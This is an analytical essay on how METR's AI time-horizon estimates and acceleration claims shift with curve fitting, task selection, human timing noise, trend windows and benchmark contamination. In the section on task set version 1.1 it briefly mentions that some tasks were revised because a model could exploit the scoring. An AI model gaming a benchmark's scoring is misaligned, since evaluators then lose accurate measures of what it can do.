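This happens because a logistic curve gives a strong model an almost perfect chance on a task of a few seconds, so a failure there counts heavily against the fit. If the curve put the chance of failure at 0.1%, one failure would count as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Failures on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen a model's headline horizon, which is measured at 50%. Results on long tasks could prevent this shift, but the set has no tasks over 30 hours.

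Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some used a different mathematical shape, and some averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Most of them brought the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. To see which methods predict best, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested each curve on the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

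The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving these out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were probably genuine, since the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. If so, the drop is better explained by the small number of tasks than by cheating.

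The measured horizon also depends on how accurately task lengths are estimated. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to inflate the longest task times, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Barry also added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, but the method is shaky because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the result.

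The table lists the estimates for Opus 4.6, some of them calculated from Barry's percentages. The last column applies a threshold of one eight-hour working day.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | A working day at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | yes |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h | yes |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | yes |
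| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | no |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min | no |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | no |

At an 80% success rate, every analysis in the table falls far short of a working day. At 50%, the verdict depends on which of several defensible analyses is used. All six values fit inside the published 95% confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes values below a working day, so it alone was reason not to give a firm yes.

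### Two meanings of 80 percent

Barry's alternatives mostly keep METR's assumption that a task's length determines its difficulty. Jonas Moss dropped that assumption in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the students' right and wrong answers. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as questions. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

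Moss then tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. Quadratic growth in ability makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve makes it level off. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. This table shows the average predicted dates for tasks of one month and of 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year length with the AI Futures group's forecasts of fully automated coding.

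| Growth in ability | One month at 50% | One month at 80%, typical task | One month at 80%, random task | 125 years at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Jul 2032 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Dec 2029 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Jun 2030 |

Forecasts are much safer for thresholds close to the data than for distant ones. At 50% success, the saturating curve almost never reaches a time horizon of one month or 125 years. The choice among the other curve shapes changes the forecast date for the one-month horizon by up to ten months and for the 125-year horizon by more than two and a half years. At 80% success on a random task, it changes the one-month date by up to 21 months.

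The middle columns differ because "80% success" can refer to a typical task of a given length or to one drawn at random. Suppose that one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and a model succeeds on 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Its success rate is 80% on a typical one-hour task but only 65% on a random one, because the hard tasks fall further below 80% than the easy ones can rise above it. The random-task rate is more relevant to a user who doesn't know in advance which kind of task is coming. At 50%, the two rates agree because the easy and hard tasks balance out.

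Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons describe the typical task and so overstate what models can do about tenfold. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss got 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for a randomly chosen one.

Researchers who work on METR's estimates disagreed in the comments. They pointed out that METR fits each curve to all attempts at all tasks, so easy and hard tasks of the same length are already mixed together. This spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon, which puts METR's figure closer to the random draw. One of them had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the experts' guesses about task length as real differences in difficulty. Moss conceded that it was wrong to say that METR's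 method measures the typical task, but did not accept that it cleanly measures the random draw either.

METR's side has the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian define a model's success curve as its average success over tasks of a given length, which is the same as its chance of success on a randomly drawn task of that length. One of their statistical models estimates the spread in task difficulty and averages over it, as Moss wanted. For the strongest AI models, the resulting curve is nearly the same as the plain logistic curve, so a tenfold overstatement is unlikely.

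Nguyen and Fithian found a fault in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. When they dropped the assumption of equal increases, their best estimates beat the logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve of their measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals.

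The correction does not change the overall picture much. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the points almost matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart tracks ability well, even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

### Using people as the threshold

Neither 50% nor 80% has any special connection with human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing them with the success rate of the people METR timed, many of whom failed. On METR's fitted curve, these people's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 98 minutes, so by that measure GPT-5 had already overtaken them in 2025. But their success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, and they were still more reliable on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

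The proposed horizon is the length at which the two curves cross. If *s* is a model's slope per doubling of task length and *h* its 50% horizon, and *s*ₕ and *h*ₕ are the same quantities for people, the curves cross at

log₂ *t* = (*s* × log₂ *h* − *s*ₕ × log₂ *h*ₕ) / (*s* − *s*ₕ)

Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The two measures grow at different rates because the new one also responds to changes in slope. As models' slopes approach the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows towards infinity.

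Claude Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40, close to the human slope of 0.38, and the post calculates a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking the figure literally. If the model's slope had been 0.41, the figure would have been almost a thousand times smaller.

METR has played down its human success rates because the participants had little incentive to persevere with long tasks. The post replies that an imperfect human comparison is still better than a fixed percentage that isn't based on human performance. It also tests the objection by assuming that better-motivated people would have succeeded on 50% of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's curve. The horizon of Opus 4.5 then falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below that of an older OpenAI model. The forecast date for AI to overtake people at every task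 length moves much less, from September to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would have succeeded on 80% of those tasks.

Comparing AI with people is the right way to judge whether it is at "human level", but the point where their success curves cross is a bad way to report the comparison. Success rates at a fixed task length are easier to interpret. At 16 hours, the fitted curves give Opus 4.5 a success rate of about 33% and METR's participants 22%. The model does better than the people METR timed but worse than people who would succeed half the time. It is still unclear how often motivated professionals would succeed, which METR could find out by paying some of them properly.

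### Unsteady horizons, steady growth

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes them and accounts for the uncertainty from having few timings per task and from relying on guesses. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, since a task that defeats some people would take the average person longer than it took those who succeeded. Barry's corrections for noise lowered the newest horizons by a similar amount, so it isn't clear whether the published values are too high or too low.

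ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, which would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

If METR's participants were all slower than ordinary professionals by the same factor, every task length would be too long by that factor, and so would every horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the trend line would shift up but keep the same slope. At 4.3 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress. Timing errors can therefore easily distort estimates of how many hours of work AI can do, but even quite large ones can leave the estimated growth rate intact, at least for a given period of models.

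An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

### Past sixteen hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, and the chart has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's set of tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR had expanded the set in January, but only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. In the discussion of Moss's post, METR's statistician said that people had completed only about five of the thirty longest. Opus 4.6 solved 14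 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time, according to Cotra, who works at METR.

Adding longer tasks helps, but it can't guarantee that the scale will mean the same thing for those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with the time humans take, as it does below 30 hours. It might level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case a month-long task would be barely harder for AI than a week-long one.

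Cotra points out that METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. Most software projects that take months are partly like this, and teams routinely divide them into pieces that take a few days or weeks. If projects could be divided perfectly, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and a six-month horizon wouldn't let them do anything more. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since people benefit from understanding the whole project, but thinks it may work for a surprisingly large class of software. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need, which would reduce the measured length of tasks that are easy to divide.

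METR published its new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In March, it was still in doubt whether Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take a working day.

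In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When no attempt succeeds, as in the first task, lowering the required success rate from 80% to 50% doesn't change the verdict. For open-ended work, the verdict depends on whether the ability being measured includes judgement. Most of METR's earlier tasks left judgement out by design because a program had to be able to mark the answers.

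Data from inside the AI companies suggest that the omission matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on the companies' own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since these aren't METR's own measurements of the models. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half to close at METR's latest rate, or longer if, as Naam argues, horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

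## How the start and end of a trend line change the story

A later starting date can cut the doubling time of METR's time horizons by more than half, while timing errors barely affect it. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, all ending with the models of late 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. At these rates, it grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

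Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in calculating a horizon, so the method does not force horizons onto a straight line. The dates matter only when someone fits a trend to the finished estimates. If growth had been steady, every starting date would have given roughly the same doubling time. Instead, the doubling time gets shorter as the start moves later, which suggests that growth sped up. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure, they reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and said that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

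A short period also gives a less certain slope. If *n* models are spread evenly over a period of length *W*, and their scatter around the line is σ, the standard error of the slope is about

SE(slope) = σ√12 / (*W*√*n*)

Halving the period at the same rate of releases also halves the number of models, which makes the slope 2.8 times as uncertain. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 is the most current of the three but also the least certain. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no range for the one since 2024.

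### The same years with different tasks

METR calculated these figures just after replacing version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could exploit the scoring.

| Models released from | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
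| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older models did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, and recent models did better, which made the trend line steeper. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and a later GPT-4's from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new tasks, though the number of doublings per year rises by 26%.

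METR had also moved to different testing software, but this had little effect. Three models had nearly the same horizons on the new tasks in the old and new software. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for the new series. It reused their old horizons, so the earliest points on the longest trend line, which starts in 2019, could not change. This may partly explain why the 2019 figure looks stable.

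### Three dates for a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5.0

The table shows when each doubling time would reach that point and what it would have predicted for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

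| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for September 2026 | 167 hours reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the forecast by 17 months, more than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon does. METR's range for that horizon is 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, the low end gives a date of January 2028 and the high end gives April 2027, a difference of nine months.

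These predictions can now be compared with a measurement. Faisal reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 97 days between the two models. If it means anywhere from 30 to 50 hours, the doubling time is between 88 and 114 days. The trend since 2024 therefore gave the best prediction of the three, and the trend since 2019 was much too slow. The comparison is imperfect because METR measured Astra on a new set with much longer tasks. If the horizon grows from 40 hours at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about April 2027.

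The shortest window will not always win. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* considers a world in which the growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration, driven by a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. In that world growth starts to slow in 2026 and is back to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. In general, if a fast period lasts *L* months, with a doubling time of *T*_fast instead of *T*_slow, it puts AI ahead of the old trend by

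lead = *L* × (*T*_slow / *T*_fast − 1)

With these numbers, the lead is 24 months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also treats the speed-up as a one-time effect, but predicts a lead of less than a year if the boost from reinforcement learning ends soon. A doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026 shows that the predicted slowdown has not started, but we can't tell from it how long the fast growth will last.

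### Finding a bend

Saying that progress "accelerated in 2024" means replacing one straight trend line with two that meet at a bend. The bent line always fits at least as well, because a straight line is a bent line whose two slopes are equal. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* gives an extreme case, in which the extra parameter only serves to fit the last data point exactly. An analyst who tries many dates for the bend and keeps the best one is more likely to mistake random scatter for acceleration, since scatter will usually make some date look like a turning point.

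One remedy is to charge a penalty for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. For a line fitted by least squares to *n* points, it is

BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* × ln(*n*)

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, *k* is the number of parameters and a lower value is better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 12 models, it must therefore reduce the squared errors by about 34% before BIC prefers it. With 30 models, a reduction of 20% is enough.

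The other remedy is to fit each curve to only the earlier data and check how well it predicts the later data. A curve that bends only to fit noise will tend to predict badly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies both remedies to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index built from several mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML V2, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

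Epoch AI prepared four versions of each data set. One included only models that beat every earlier release, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record-setters' scores into a daily series, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing straight lines between records. Interpolating between records keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

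It then fitted eight curves: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a bend if BIC favoured one, a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI started with a short run of data, ending in January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. It fitted each curve, measured the curve's prediction errors, added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of a daily series, would change which curve came first.

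On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. The conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

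WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not targeted in their recent training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

The three measures that agree are not fully independent, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. People also proposed splitting the data at reasoning models after seeing what those models did. Testing on later data reduces this problem but can't remove it, since nobody in 2023 would have listed that split among the candidate curves.

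The trend line's end date also mattered. METR still defends its exponential trend on its time horizons page by citing a comparison of models released up to March 2025, in which an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. About a year later, Epoch AI had enough new models to find that a single steady exponential since 2023 was no longer the best predictor.

### Twice as fast as when?

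METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

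METR's other analyses of the data gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. All of these estimates are above 1, so they all support the verdict that progress has sped up, but whether its pace has doubled depends on the analysis. METR's overall judgement is also "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The comparison period easily gets lost in retelling. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. A year before the report was November 2025, just after the faster period began, but METR's baseline is the 19 months before the faster period.

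In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up, OpenAI in 2024 with its reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, METR's baseline includes both slow and fast progress for OpenAI but only slow progress for Anthropic.

Suppose a company doubled its pace at the start of September 2024 and stayed there. Between March 2024 and October 2025, it would have spent about six months at the old pace and 13 at the new one, averaging 1.7 times the old pace. METR's comparison would show an acceleration of only 1.2 times, even though the company had doubled its pace just as Anthropic did. This could help explain why the estimate for all developers is lower. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks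 than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist's account also changes what the acceleration means. If Anthropic's change of pace is the same reasoning-model boost that OpenAI had earlier, it says less about AI speeding up AI research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

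A second dispute is whether the slope changed at all. A one-off jump can look like a steeper trend if the window is short. If scores usually rise by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 5, growth that year is 15 points, or 1.5 times the usual rate. Over four years, the same jump raises average growth to only 11.25 points a year.

Anthropic's Mythos models were a jump in capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed several explanations for the rapid progress of spring 2026. One was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, but Todd found a one-off increase in model size more plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

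Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that with only public models, one can still argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the newest internal models makes that argument much harder and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a compromise also fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

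Outsiders can question the ratio of 1.9, but they can't properly rerun the analysis with their own baselines because much of the evidence is hidden. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

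### A sevenfold speed-up in pretraining

OpenAI's trend bends in a different year when measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two line segments to these losses, meeting in February 2026. Their logarithmic measure fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, about seven months would bring as much improvement as the previous four years.

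The baseline was unusually slow because pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So OpenAI's acceleration began in 2024 if the measure is the ECI, and in 2026 if it is pretraining loss.

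gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the bend may be a recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, some of the progress after the bend belongs to the years before it. Averaging METR's two fitted slopes over the two years before February 2026 and the nine months after it gives a fall of about 0.059 a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of seven.

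gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. The objection seems right about the headline, because a baseline that includes a long stall makes any recovery look dramatic. It doesn't make the recent improvement any less real. But it is a reason not to assume that loss will keep falling at the new rate once OpenAI has caught up.

The early part of the line may also be flawed. Language models read text in small units called tokens, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the acceleration.

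Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's unreleased model but left it out of their fit. In the Anthropic assessment, METR included unreleased models, which raised the estimate. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison between the two companies should treat unreleased models the same way.

### Counting discoveries instead

Measures of AI's output need a baseline too. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR (2026) collected public records of discoveries to see whether AI had led to more of them. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply from 2025 to 2026, across many projects and within individual ones such as Firefox. Human Progress quotes them as also concluding that mathematical results had accelerated somewhat and that discoveries of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically.

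For vulnerabilities, a single preceding year is a weak baseline. If 2025 was unusually quiet for a project, an ordinary 2026 would look like a surge, though this is less likely when many projects rise together. Cunningham and Rush plotted whole time series and published their source material, so other researchers can try a longer baseline. They also warn that AI agents collected and analysed all the data and that mistakes probably remain. The records include only public discoveries, so if a company kept its results secret until 2027, discoveries would appear to accelerate in the wrong year.

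### Which models get onto the chart

A trend also depends on which models someone has measured. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer to publish the result. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 but joined the chart in February 2026. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. Its next major set of measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, appeared on 20 November. Anyone using METR's chart in October to judge whether growth had slowed over the summer would have had no new data points.

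Testing an older model late can also change the trend line. Suppose the record on an index is 100 in January, 120 in April and 125 in July. A line through these records shows growth slowing after April. If someone then tests a model released in March and it scores 130, the April and July models no longer set records. The line now rises 30 points in two months and then stays flat through July.

The earliest and latest models in the window affect the trend line's slope the most. With eleven models spaced evenly over three years, doubling the horizon of the last one raises the slope by 0.15 doublings a year. With five models spaced evenly over one year, the same change raises it by 0.8. The newest models also have the least certain horizons, and an estimate of whether growth has sped up in the past year depends most on them.

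Release dates add one more distortion, because companies finish models before they release them. A constant delay shifts the trend without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster. For example, a company might finish two models 24 months apart, then hold back the earlier one for six months and the later one for two. The release dates would be 20 months apart, so the company's progress would look 20% faster than it was.

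## Test questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. If a question and its answer were online before that date, the model may have been trained on them and may recall the answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. A score on such questions can reflect memory as well as skill, so restricting the same test to questions published after the cutoff can change the verdict.

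SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, is a well-documented case. A model gets the bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the bug reports for some tasks, and that Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

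A related document in the training data can be enough to reveal an answer. In one benchmark task, the hidden tests require a new parameter that the bug report never mentions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information from the project's release notes about which version introduced the parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Anthropic kept reporting them for Claude Opus 4.7 but left out problems that showed signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

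### Dating the questions

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *LiveCodeBench* from 511 problems set in programming contests between May 2023 and May 2024. They labelled each problem with its contest date so that they could score a model separately on problems from before and after its cutoff. They also used the contest sites' difficulty ratings to drop the hardest problems and group the rest as easy, medium or hard.

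A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the clearest drop. It solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the site LeetCode and almost none of the September ones. There were only about 18 problems a month, so each monthly score has a standard error of up to 12 points, but a fall of about 60 points is far too large to be noise.

Harder problems are also unlikely to explain the drop in DeepSeek's LeetCode scores. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so every problem in the set was new to it, and its scores did not change drastically over the same months. DeepSeek's scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were fairly stable too. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek had trained on the older LeetCode problems.

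Codestral, from the French company Mistral, had a smaller drop, from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. A pass mark of 30% would give a yes on the first set and a no on the second. Suppose that both sets are equally hard and that the model always solves a problem it remembers. If it remembers a share *c* of the older problems, then

old score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × new score

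which gives *c* = (0.365 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283), or about 11%. So memory of one older problem in nine would be enough to explain the gap.

A new Olympiad paper works the same way, since no model can have trained on unpublished problems. But it has only six problems, too few to measure a gap of eight points.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

The method needs a cutoff date, and companies don't always publish one. When there was no published date, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, assumed that training data ended three months before release. DeepSeek released its models in September 2023, so the three-month rule would put their cutoff in June and treat the July and August problems as unseen. But the models' scores dropped sharply only after August, and DeepSeek's researchers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and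 August contests, so the release date was the safer choice.

Setting the cutoff too early hides contamination. If the model has seen a share *m* of the supposedly new questions, the measured gap is only (1 − *m*) times the real one. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science programming, may have this problem. It splits its tasks at June 2024 for all 16 models, although some of the models came out in 2026 and have probably trained on later data. On average, the models scored 3.5% lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by eight points on the older tasks and trailed it by three on the newer ones, but there were only 96 newer tasks, so the reversal could be due to chance.

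Even a published cutoff date can mislead, because it often describes the first and largest stage of training, and later stages can add newer material, including test questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately trained further on benchmark questions. This raised accuracy on the original questions by about 19 points relative to paraphrases of them. Llama 2's original training data did not change, so its published cutoff would not have revealed the leak.

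The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the stated one. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data may contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

A model with web access can look up a fix published yesterday, so its training cutoff no longer limits which answers it can find. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test procedure that blocks such look-ups, but states that the procedure doesn't prevent memorisation during training, since the public fixes are older than the models tested.

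### Drops without memory, and memory without a drop

Scores can fall after the cutoff simply because the later questions are harder. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, whatever their date. If 70% of the older questions are easy but only 40% of the newer ones are, its score falls from 65% to 50% with no contamination at all. The remedy is to compare questions of equal difficulty and average the gaps:

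adjusted gap = Σ *w*ᵢ × (old scoreᵢ − new scoreᵢ)

where *i* stands for a difficulty level and *w*ᵢ for its weight. In the example, the adjusted gap is zero.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, compares scores on tasks from before and after the underlying model's training cutoff. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 42 on those from after it, but on hard tasks it scored 12 before and 20 after. Across agents and difficulty levels, scores were not consistently higher on older tasks. With only 40 tasks in total, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

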